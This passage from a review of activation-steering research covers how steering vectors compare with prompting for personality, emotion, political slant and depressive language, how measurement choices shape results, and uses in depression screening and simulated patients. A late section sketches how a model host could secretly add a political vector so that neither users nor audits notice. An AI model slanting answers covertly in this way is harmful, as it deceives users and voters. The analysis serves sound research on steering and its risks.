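| Llama | Second vector with its overlap removed | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points on the trait score. When the researchers combined four vectors for the summaries and emails, most methods scored around zero or below on the judge's scale from −2 to 2, so the texts generally didn't show the requested traits. Averaging kept the text coherent but diluted each vector. With two vectors, each gets half the total strength, and with four, each gets a quarter. The researchers kept the total strength fixed and think it probably needs to rise with the number of traits.

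### Text quality

Diallo and colleagues found that texts generally stayed clear up to a steering strength of about 0.15. Clarity fell most sharply for disgust and surprise, and only slightly for sadness and joy. Ratings for disgust and fear peaked at 0.35, well above the strength at which texts began to lose clarity. At least for those two emotions, the strongest effect possible with clear text is therefore smaller than the maximum effect.

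In the summarisation experiments, quality dropped substantially beyond a steering strength of 2 in either direction. Models first invented facts that suited the target, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering readability, probably because a positive summary of a negative article needs positive facts that the article may not contain. Political slant also depends on content, and the invented quotations that Tam found look like the same kind of failure.

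A fluency test won't catch this. Blas and colleagues used a classifier that scores whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and stopped increasing the steering strength when the scores fell. Their example of fluent steering is an essay on the film *Finding Nemo* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote while they switched between three vectors. Under the sadism vector, the essay describes the young fish's anxious father as "a master of manipulation and control". The sentences are grammatical, but they misrepresent the film.

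### Steering compared with prompting

Blas and colleagues compared their vectors with Personality Prompting, an established method for giving a model a personality through its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated answers to the open questions from 1 to 5 for each trait. The overall score averages

(score when steered toward the trait) + 6 − (score when steered away from it)

over the five traits, with a maximum of 10. The vectors beat the prompts in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 percent. They lost in two Gemma models, and the third loss is the small Gemma model on which the method had failed.

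Those percentages are hard to interpret because a method with no effect would score 6, not 0. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the vectors scored 8.5 and the prompts 7.3, which the paper counts as a 16 percent gain. Measured from 6, the vectors gained 2.5 points and the prompts 1.3, so the vectors had almost twice the effect. In Gemma-3-27B, the vectors scored 7.5 and the prompts 9.0, so the prompts had twice the effect. Across the 13 models, the vectors averaged 8.6 and the prompts 8.3.

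The comparison also gave the vectors an advantage. The researchers searched through every layer and many strengths for each trait and direction, whereas the prompts followed a published recipe. They also appear to have used the same scenarios to choose the settings and to compare the methods, although the scorers were different. The comparison would be fairer if they searched as widely for good prompts and tested both methods on new scenarios.

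Combining a prompt with a vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. Braun and colleagues also found that the combination was strongest in summaries. In Gemma 12B, moving sentiment by half a point on its scale took a vector strength of about 1.5 without a prompt and about 0.5 with one. Since quality falls as strength rises, this lower strength could be the most practical advantage of combining them.

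In the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whether steering or prompting works better depends on the steering strength. The scores are averages over summaries of news articles.

| Method | Topic focus | Sentiment | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Prompt encouraging the target | 0.16 | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
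| Vector, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

Lower reading difficulty scores are better because the goal is simpler text. At a strength of 1, the vector and the prompt performed about equally well. At a strength of 2, the vector controlled topic and sentiment much better than the prompt did, but it was worse at reducing reading difficulty. Prompting had almost no effect on text quality in any model. In larger models, the two methods gave similar control.

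### Why the studies disagree

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which Blas and Ferrara also co-wrote, found that prompting beat similar vectors. Blas and colleagues attribute this to earlier work testing too narrow a range of strengths. A search that rescales a vector to length 1 and tries strengths up to 1.5 will miss a best setting thousands of units away. Their new unit and open-ended search address this. But they also edited only the activations of the generated answer and changed how they built the vectors, so the wider search may not fully explain the reversal.

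A weak setting may also explain why the difference vector did so much worse than a plain prompt in the follow-up by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. Any comparison of steering and prompting depends partly on the particular vector and prompt used, and either method can do worse if it is set up carelessly.

The studies also use different criteria for success. Blas and colleagues looked for the strongest effect that left the text fluent. Someone who cares more about accuracy would accept a smaller effect and might prefer a prompt. A vector might still be preferable for adjusting the effect gradually, even if a prompt can produce a stronger one.

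### How far can system prompts move political answers?

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts alone on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each of its 12 system prompts described a political persona in 70 to 250 words. The personas covered four directions at three intensities each: economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian. Each model answered 70 questionnaire items ten times with each prompt and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 answers. The models could choose only from five grades of agreement.

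The choice of prompt explained 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent of either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts' share is high partly because they wrote the prompts to cover the whole political range. For example, if one prompt produces scores of 10 and 20 in two models and another produces 80 and 90, the prompts explain 98 percent of the variation. If the first prompt instead produces 45 and 55 and the second 55 and 65, the prompts explain only 50 percent, although the models still differ by 10 points.

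A model can resist the prompts without raising the models' share of the variation, although Bućan and colleagues argue that the small share is more informative because resistance would have raised it. If one model moves from 10 to 90 and another stays at 50 whatever the prompt, both average 50 and the models' share is zero. The difference appears instead in the interaction between prompt and model, which accounted for 8 percent of the variation in economic scores and 5 percent in social scores. Both figures are small, so the models seem to have followed the prompts to a similar degree.

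A persona prompt that begins "You believe" tells the model which answers to give, and the questionnaire tests whether it can work out what such a person would tick, not whether it would write a consistent essay from that position. Prompts did shift the models' questionnaire answers substantially, and the researchers report a refusal rate of only 1.19 percent, even when they explicitly allowed the models to refuse. A steering method that shifts questionnaire answers has to be compared with prompting before anyone can claim it offers more control.

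### How the measure affects the verdict

The best vector for forced-choice questions can differ from the best one for open text. Blas and colleagues asked a model whether statements described it, then built one kind of vector from the activations of its "Yes" and "No" answers and another from those of the statements themselves. The table shows how often each kind was the best of six methods, with ties counted for every method involved.

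| Difference-in-means vector built from | Personality questionnaire | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "No" answers | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| First-person statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |

A researcher who tested only the questionnaire would have thought the yes-or-no vector was a reasonable choice. Relying on a probe would have been even more misleading, because probes on the yes-or-no activations classified the test examples perfectly in every case, while probes on the statement activations did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

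This limits what we can conclude about essays from the work of Tan and colleagues. They added vectors built from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, and some of the reversals they found may be specific to that format, which they name as a limitation. The same caution applies to steering experiments that used the Political Compass Test or a depression questionnaire.

Changes in phrasing and answer format can also alter a model's position on a political questionnaire, as Bućan and colleagues acknowledge. They contrast their result with an earlier audit that varied the questionnaire's wording but kept the persona fixed. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The two studies reached almost opposite results because they varied different things.

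Two reasonable measures of the same answers can disagree about which direction is easier to steer. Suppose an unsteered model is at 70 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), a push to the left brings it to 95, and a push to the right brings it to 20. The push to the right moved the model further (50 points, compared with 25), but the push to the left brought it closer to the extreme (5 points away, compared with 20). Bućan and colleagues think this explains some of the conflicting findings about whether models move more easily to the left or the right. Kim and colleagues' unsteered essays were left of centre, so the same problem could arise with steering vectors.

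An automatic scorer of open text may reward vocabulary instead of the position a text takes. For example, a classifier that associates the word "socialism" with conservatives could score "Calling public health insurance socialism is a scare tactic" as right-leaning, although the sentence defends a left-wing policy. A vector trained on the same kind of text as the classifier could then get a high score by producing more of that vocabulary without changing the argument. To save money during their search, Blas and colleagues used a classifier that compares an answer with the statements used to produce the vector, without access to the question. They describe it as a measure of style, and for the final comparison they used GPT-5.1, which was given the question.

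Automatic scorers can also miss effects that people see. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger, human ratings rose by more than two points, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. The classifier scored much of the change as disgust. A low score from a single classifier is therefore weak evidence that steering failed.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) addresses this by scoring emotional steering with three measures: the emotion classifier that Diallo and colleagues used, a word list for positive and negative language, and GPT-5.5 as an independent judge. Agreement between the three makes it less likely that the result comes from a flaw in one classifier. But the classifier and the word list can both respond to vocabulary, so a test of political steering would also need a judge who reads the question and identifies which side the answer takes.

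## Do the results hold across model families and sizes?

Most researchers who have steered political leaning or depressive language used open chat models with two to nine billion parameters. The table covers the studies described so far but leaves out models that researchers analysed without steering, such as the Qwen model for which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed the quota.

| Study | Target | Models steered |
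|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Political slant of essays | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political Compass answers | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Hu and colleagues | Four political dimensions | Mistral-7B in the example answers (vectors from eight models, 1B to 8B) |
| Tam | Partisanship | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Political neutrality | Mistral-7B and a DeepSeek chat model of about 7B |
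| Anthropic | Social and political bias | Claude 3 Sonnet (size not public) |
| Lee and colleagues | Symptoms of depression and mania | Twelve Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, mainly Qwen3-32B |
| Onysk and Huys | PHQ-9 answers | Gemma-2-9B |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, first paper | Politics, depression, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, follow-up | Politics, depression and other concepts | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B |

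These studies also used different texts, methods and measures, so a difference between their results may not be due to the model family. Even results from a single model can differ widely. Gurgurov and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's English questionnaire answers in the intended direction under every wording they tried, while some of Tam's completions from the same model supported the wrong side. To compare families, researchers have to use the same method on each model.

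### Locked answers

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, tested whether steering a model with emotion vectors also changes its political answers. The models were Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Their main test was the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes for voters before elections. As *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, the user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral on a series of statements, such as one that the EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes. The tool then ranks the parties by how well their official positions match the user's answers.

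In Mistral, positive emotions pushed answers to the left and negative emotions pushed them to the right. But 89 percent of Qwen's answers and 95 percent of Gemma's stayed the same under steering. The Wahl-O-Mat usually has 38 statements. If this version did too, steering could have had a visible effect on only four of Qwen's answers and two of Gemma's.

Hollbeck and colleagues interpreted the political results only for models whose emotion vectors passed a diagnostic check and whose answers varied enough to measure. Only Mistral met both conditions. A second experiment shows why such a check matters. The researchers built a vector from the contrast between deontological reasoning, which judges actions by rules and duties, and consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by outcomes. They tested it on moral questions before turning to politics.

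In Mistral, this vector changed the moral answers in the predicted direction, with an average slope of −0.50 (p = 0.011), but it had no comparable effect on either of two political tests. Because the vector did change the moral answers, the lack of a comparable political effect is evidence about whether moral reasoning and politics are connected. In Gemma, the vector had no effect even on the moral questions, so a lack of political change there would not be evidence either way.

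A locked answer can still lean left or right. A model that agrees with a tax cut under every emotion vector has a fixed position on taxes, which may be well to the right. Another model could be locked on "neutral" for every statement because it avoids taking sides, and the percentage of locked answers would be the same.

A locked answer also doesn't prove that steering had no effect inside the model. Under the log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues, a push that lowers the probability of "agree" from 50 to 12 percent would lower it only to 99.3 percent if it started at 99.9 percent. A researcher who records only the most probable option would see the first answer change but not the second.

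The party rankings in Mistral also stayed the same across all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions rather than partisan identity. However, a ranking can stay the same even when the scores behind it change quite a lot. If a model's answers match one party on 26 statements and another on 18, and steering moves three answers from the first party's position to the second's, the totals become 23 and 21 and the first party still ranks higher. The rankings could therefore stay fixed even if the model has no separate representation of partisan identity.

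If negative emotions move Mistral's policy answers to the right, a depression vector that contains general negativity might do so too. Researchers could check this by steering a model toward depressive language and then giving it a political questionnaire.

### The best method varies

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts and steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tested control of personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of detail, but didn't test politics or depression. For sentiment, the broadest level is a general request, such as for an enthusiastic answer. The second specifies how to express the sentiment, for example with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires particular wording, such as "hooray".

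Each of the three areas had eight targets at each level. For every target, the researchers had 70 pairs of matching and non-matching answers for building a vector, and 30 questions for testing it. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean penalises a low score on any one measure. An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

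The table shows the overall scores averaged across the three areas. The prompt included three worked examples. The trained vector comes from RePS, a method that learns a direction from preferences between matching and non-matching answers.

| Model | Method | General target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
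| Gemma-2-9B | Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference in means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained vector | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained vector | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

In every model, prompts worked well at all three levels, and the difference-in-means vector almost never produced the exact wording. But for general targets, vectors did as well as prompts in Gemma, while prompts did clearly better in Llama. For general targets about language, such as making text more redundant, the difference in means scored highest in Gemma, the trained vector in Qwen and the prompt in Llama, although the trained vector's lead in Qwen was only 0.08 points.

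By contrast, in the 14-model personality comparison by Blas and colleagues, the only three models on which vectors did worse than prompts were all Gemma models. Together, the results don't show that Gemma models are especially easy to steer with vectors. The two studies used different methods, targets and generations of Gemma, so model family alone is a poor guide to which method will work.

### The right strength varies more

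Xu and colleagues searched for the best steering strength for each target in each model. When they steered with the difference in means, the best strength across the eight general personality targets averaged 5.0 in Gemma, 5.5 in Qwen and 3.9 in Llama. The choice of layer may explain part of this gap, because they edited Gemma and Qwen about halfway through the network but Llama at layer 12 of 32.

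The trained vector's best strengths differ much more, ranging from 10 to 24 in Gemma and from 1 to 8 in the other two models. The researchers probably searched different ranges, since the two sets of values don't overlap and all of Gemma's are even. If so, these figures don't show how much the models themselves differ.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* found large differences in the strength needed to steer three smaller models. Its researchers steered each model toward 150 concepts, with 50 prompts per concept. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, steering along a probe's weights took about 20 times as much strength as steering along the difference in means to get a similar effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe needed less than a twentieth of the strength it needed in the other two models. A researcher who chose a probe strength in Llama and reused it in Gemma might see no effect and wrongly conclude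 that Gemma is hard to steer. Even when the researchers varied the strength, the difference in means succeeded in only 22 percent of cases in Gemma and 16 percent in Llama.

Such differences arise partly because some models have much larger activations than others. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the typical length of the activation at the layer they edited. They added vectors of length 1, multiplied by the steering strength, to make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. The table's usable range is the range of steering strengths at which few or no outputs failed by running on, repeating or stopping without an answer. The last column divides that range by the activation's length.

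| Model | Activation length | Usable strengths | Share of activation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | −64% to 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | −38% to 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | −15% to 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | −50% to 50% |

The highest usable strength is 50 times larger in Gemma than in Mistral. Measured as a share of activation length, it differs only about sixfold across the models, from 15 percent in Qwen to 85 percent in Llama, so rescaling removes most, but not all, of the difference. The limits are approximate because the researchers tried only certain strengths. In Qwen, for example, failures appeared at 60, so the true limit could be anywhere between 40 and 60.

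### Compressed models

People who run open models often use versions compressed to save memory, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Bhandari and Wade compared the four models at 16 bits per weight with versions at 8 and 4 bits, leaving the activations at higher precision. They built a new vector for each version from the same contrastive pairs.

Compression barely changed the directions. The cosine similarity between the 16-bit vector and the compressed model's own vector was at least 0.989 at 8 bits and between 0.945 and 0.990 at 4 bits. This suggests that a vector from the full model might also work in a compressed copy, but Bhandari and Wade left that test for future work.

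They also tested whether steering does more damage to a compressed model. Because one version might respond more than another to the same steering strength, they first found the strength that changed sentiment by the same amount in each version. They then measured how much accuracy fell on 200 school maths problems. They ran this test only on Qwen, Llama and Mistral, because Gemma needed a much wider range of strengths.

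At 16 bits, steering reduced accuracy by two to five percentage points. At 8 bits, the average drop was 1.0 point smaller than at 16 bits, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 3 points as equivalent, so they count this as no meaningful difference. At 4 bits, the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, which is too wide to show whether the drop was equivalent to the one at 16 bits.

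Compression sometimes reduced accuracy more than steering did. Before any steering, Mistral solved 54.5 percent of the maths problems at 16 bits, 48.0 percent at 8 bits and 36.5 percent at 4 bits. The other three models lost between two and five points at 4 bits. Steering appeared to lower accuracy less in the 4-bit Mistral than in the 16-bit version, but the 4-bit version started 18 points lower and so had less room to fall.

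Changing the length of the reasoning was less predictable at every level of compression. Steering toward longer reasoning lengthened it gradually until the text reached the length limit. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut it by only 12 to 30 percent, depending on the model, before slightly stronger steering produced empty answers. Bhandari and Wade's results show that steering can fail differently in the two directions along a vector, though they didn't steer political leaning or depressive language. A political vector might also have a wider usable range toward one pole than the other.

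### Larger models

The first conceptor paper by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues comes closest to testing whether model size affects political steering. Its win ratios were higher in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B, by about two standard errors for politics and one for depressive language. But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the researchers chose the steering settings separately for each model.

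In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested more model sizes, but steered the models with prompts. They asked eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer the Political Compass Test as a centrist or as someone from one of the test's four quadrants. For each combination of model, compression level and persona, they sampled 300 versions of the test, which varied in language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details.

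The larger models gave more clearly different answers for the different personas, but most of the models didn't move in the authoritarian direction when the prompt asked for an authoritarian left-winger. Larger models may be better at understanding a written role, so the clearer differences don't show that they would also respond better to a vector.

A result near the centre of the compass can be misleading. Debevc and colleagues averaged each unsteered model's results over different orders of the answer options. This is a sensible way to cancel a preference for, say, the first option, but it also places a model at the centre if it always picks the first option or answers at random. The smallest models did score near the centre, and they warn against reading this as centrism. Steering such a model could make its answers more or less random, yet its position on the compass might hardly change.

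The same problem could affect claims about size and political bias. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested unsteered models on Wahl-O-Mat statements and reported that political bias increases with the number of parameters. Larger models may hold stronger views, or their answers may depend more consistently on the content of the statements. Strong views may take stronger steering to shift, while a model that barely responds to the content may not have a stable position to shift.

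### From text to images

In the University of Chicago master's thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) extended Kim and colleagues' method to Janus-Pro, a model that generates both text and images. The steering direction came from text prompts about members of Congress. Adding it during image generation changed the style of the pictures and the kinds of people in them, although the prompts contained no explicit visual instructions. Zhang describes these changes as stereotypical. These image results come from one model, so they can't show whether model families differ.

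### Why might the models respond differently?

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, is one possible reason. Qwen and Gemma may have learned firmer answers to political questions than Mistral did. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) starts from the view that the training after pretraining largely determines what a model will and won't do.

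Kim and colleagues' results partly support this. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b had the same pretraining but different chat training. Steering affected slant clearly less in Vicuna, and these two models from one family differed about as much as Llama and Mistral did. But Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from a base model also worked in its chat version, so chat training does not always block steering.

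The models' activations may also differ in ways that affect steering, though the directions for emotions seem fairly similar across families. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues compared the direction along which emotion vectors vary most with how positive or negative the emotions are. The correlation was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to the 0.81 that earlier work found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

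The size of the activations is a more likely problem. Qwen and Gemma, the two models with locked answers, also have the longest activations in Bhandari and Wade's measurements, about 26 and 39 times as long as Mistral's. A push of the same absolute size would therefore be far weaker relative to the activations in Qwen and Gemma. If Hollbeck and colleagues did not adjust their steering strengths for this, the answers may have been locked because the push was too small.

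The third possibility is the answer format, since a questionnaire can miss changes that would appear in an essay. Debevc and colleagues found that a model's position on the compass changed when it wrote free text before choosing an option. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) likewise concludes that measured political bias depends on the test used.

An experiment could separate these explanations by steering the base and chat versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with vectors built from the same texts. The researchers would first check that each vector shifts the trait it was built to shift in each model. They would use the same prompts for both versions, with a few example answers so that the base models can follow the format.

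| Change to the experiment | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Steer both the base and the chat version | Instruction tuning: the base model's answers move while the chat model's stay locked |
| Set strengths as a share of activation length and raise them until the text degenerates | Activation size: Qwen and Gemma respond at about the same share as Mistral |
| Record the probability of every option and also ask for a short essay | Answer format: the probabilities or the essays change while the chosen option stays the same |

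The judge for the essays would have to ignore tone, since an emotion vector could make a text angrier without changing its politics. In their follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues told their judge to consider only the political position, and not to count emotional tone, aggression, party names or political keywords as evidence on their own.

The researchers would also have to test the changes in combination, because more than one explanation may be right. For example, a chat model's answer might stay the same at a steering strength that changes the base model's answer, but change at a higher strength.

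## How can such steering be used or misused, and what does it do to safety?

Researchers have tried using steering to improve depression screening and to make chatbots more restrained in conversations about mental health. An operator could also use it to slant a model's answers without telling users. Even well-meant steering can have side effects, because a vector for an emotion may change a model's accuracy, biases and choices as well as its tone.

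### Screening Reddit posts for depression

*Navigating through the hidden embedding space* steers a model that assesses people's posts for mental health symptoms. Earlier work had found that small models assess mental health less accurately than large ones. The researchers suspected that small models have a "cautious bias", treating an ambiguous post as a symptom rather than risk missing one, and tried to correct it in Llama 3.1 8B.

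The first task was to decide whether a Reddit post helps answer one of the 21 questions on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about symptoms such as sadness, loss of interest and poor sleep. The model had to output 1 if the post was relevant and 0 if it wasn't. A post about the writer's own years of sadness is relevant to the question on sadness, but one about a friend who feels down is not.

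For each question, the researchers recorded the model's middle-layer activations at the answer, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. They then subtracted the wrong-answer average from the right-answer average, which produced 21 vectors. Each vector points from wrong answers toward right ones, so it isn't a depression vector in the usual sense.

They then used separate data to choose a steering strength for each question. On the test posts, steering raised the number of irrelevant posts that the model identified correctly from 4,345 to 5,136, while the number of relevant posts it identified fell slightly, from 849 to 830. Stronger steering made the model miss many more relevant posts. It found only 696 of them at a strength of 1 for every question, and 322 at a strength of 2.

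False alarms remained common because the dataset has almost eight irrelevant posts for every relevant one. If the test set contained 40 percent of each class, as the researchers' split implies, about one in five of the posts that the unsteered model marked as relevant were actually relevant, compared with about one in four after steering.

The imbalance also suggests a simpler explanation for the gain. The right answer is 0 for an irrelevant post and 1 for a relevant one. If most of the posts used to compute a vector were irrelevant, "right minus wrong" mostly means "0 minus 1", and adding the vector makes the model answer 0 more often whatever the post contains. This would explain why the model missed so many relevant posts under strong steering. Requiring a higher probability before accepting a 1 might work just as well without editing any activations, but the researchers don't report that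 comparison.

In the second task, the steered model completed the whole questionnaire for 80 Reddit users who had also answered it themselves. A search program selected each user's most relevant posts for every question, and the model predicted an answer from 0 to 3. The total placed the user in one of four severity categories.

| Method | Users in the right category |
|---|---|
| Best 2021 competition entry in the comparison | 33 of 80 |
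| Qwen-2.5-72B, unsteered | 37 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 39 of 80 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, unsteered | 39 of 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, unsteered | 42 of 80 |
| Kimi K2, unsteered | 43 of 80 |

The steered model also did better than its unsteered version and about as well as much larger models, although the best and worst of the five language models differed by only six correctly classified users. The sample had an unusual mix of severities, with 34 of the 80 users in the severe category. Labeling every user severe would therefore have produced only five fewer correct answers than the steered model did.

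A model steered to judge people is easier to check than one steered to converse, because it produces a single digit that researchers can compare with a human label or with the answer of the person being judged. A conversation has no such reference answer, and an edit that works for one digit may not work over hundreds of words. The judging model's mistakes can still hurt someone if a clinic relies on them, so the researchers recommend the method only to support early screening or research, not to replace professionals.

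### Making a chatbot interpret less

In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) steered language models to try to reduce over-interpretation, in which a chatbot reads a hidden problem or something close to a diagnosis into a vague remark.

The researchers wrote 653 short messages, such as one from a person who feels unsettled and isn't sure why. Each message had a basic version and five variants with different framing. For example, one variant presented the message as a clinical note about a patient, and another added a worry about future consequences. The researchers gave the messages to seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and sorted the answers into four types, from disengaged to highly interpretive. A psychologist on the team reviewed some of the labels.

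In the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of interpretive answers rose from 35 percent for the basic message to 96 percent when it was framed as a clinical note. Some of this increase may be appropriate, because someone who writes "patient reports" is probably a professional who wants an interpretation.

To make the models more restrained, Bedoui and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations for interpretive answers and those for restrained but supportive ones, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it wrote. They tested four strengths on 50 prompts per model. Moderate steering reduced interpretive answers in several models, most clearly in Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, without producing many more disengaged answers. At higher strengths, interpretive answers partly returned in several models. Steering had little effect on some models at any strength.

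This evidence is preliminary. With 50 prompts, one answer changing type moves the rate by two percentage points, and the researchers report no control with a random direction. They left crisis language and direct mentions of self-harm out of the messages, so the experiment can't show what the edit does when a vague remark really is a warning sign. A vector that makes a chatbot less likely to look for hidden distress could also make it overlook someone in danger.

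### Simulated patients

Counsellors can practise on patients simulated with depressive language, and developers can test AI therapists on them without involving anyone who is ill. The quality of the simulation matters because practice with simulated clients changed counsellors' measured skill in a randomised study of more than ninety novices (Louie et al., 2026).

Current patient simulators work through prompts. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) created 12 simulated patients with three clinical psychologists. Each prompt gave the patient a biography, a way of speaking, a depression score and no more than four main symptoms, because real patients rarely show every symptom. Two other psychologists interviewed the simulated patients and rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms.

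A group of simulated patients can be too alike even if each one is believable. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Seven models played patients in scripted interviews, given only the intended severity of their depression, and other models rated the transcripts on the PHQ-9. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of the simulated patients had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 49 to 85 percent of real respondents. The TalkDep patients with moderate or severe depression showed the same pattern, even though their prompts named only a few main symptoms.

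The researchers explain this with their average-patient hypothesis. A model told only that a patient has moderate depression gives a middling answer to every question, whereas a real person might have severe insomnia and no guilt. Because the middling answers add up, the totals also come out too high. The table shows the median PHQ-9 totals when 17 models filled in the questionnaire directly.

| Severity in the prompt | PHQ-9 range for that severity | Median total from the models |
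|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

Patients like these are a poor test of an assessment tool, because a tool that reported every symptom as present would seem almost perfect. When the researchers instead prompted each simulated patient with a real person's profile of eight symptoms, about 19 percent of the symptoms were absent, so reporting everything as present would have scored 81 percent. The assessment tool matched the profiles on 96 to 98 percent of symptoms. The real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the missing variety in the interviews.

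Simulated patients also recover too fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with conversations in which people played or described depressed patients. Throughout the first 16 turns, over 40 percent of the human messages were stuck on the problem. The simulators moved on by about the third turn, and positive messages became more common by the fourth. A steering vector applied to every word might counter this, but its constant effect could also prevent the slow improvement that some real patients show.

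To make simulated patients differ from one another, steering would have to do more than make them all gloomier. *The Average Patient* uses information theory to show that simulated patients can differ only through information in their prompts or through chance in individual answers. A prompt that names one of four severities supplies at most two bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers. One depression vector at a fixed strength would add no information, because it would shift every patient in the same way.

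Varying the steering strengths at random wouldn't be enough either, because when the researchers added enough random noise to make the answers as varied as real ones, the symptoms no longer went together as they do in people. A steered simulator would therefore need a realistic profile for each patient and a separate vector for each symptom, including vectors to suppress symptoms the patient doesn't have. It is doubtful so far that symptoms can be controlled separately, since Lee and colleagues found that steering one symptom of depression made others more active.

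Even then, steering would have to work better than writing the profile into the prompt. The prompted patients tended to exaggerate mild symptoms. When a symptom was meant to occur on "several days", human raters scored it higher than the profile specified in 75 percent of cases. Finely adjusting the steering strength might reduce that error, but these three studies used only prompts and did not test this.

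### Slanting political answers in secret

A company that hosts an open chat model could add a political vector to the model's activations whenever it generates a reply. Users would see nothing unusual, a leaked system prompt would look harmless, and the model's weights would still match the published ones.

The company could also slant the model with a hidden prompt or by fine-tuning it. Bućan and colleagues moved questionnaire answers across most of the political range with prompts alone, so steering mainly helps the company hide the slant rather than gain more influence. But steering can also produce invented quotations, like those in Tam's completions, which could reveal the slant.

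Slanted answers matter most if they change what people think or do. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites Potter and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that conversations with chatbots may sway voters. The project also examined how much ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on users' earlier conversations, slants the answers ordinary users get.

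In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked the same questions from their own accounts. Each person asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown the memory setting.

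Repeating the questions is the best part of the design, because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway and a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. The researchers compared the gap between answers from different settings with the gap between two answers from the same setting. The gap between settings was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

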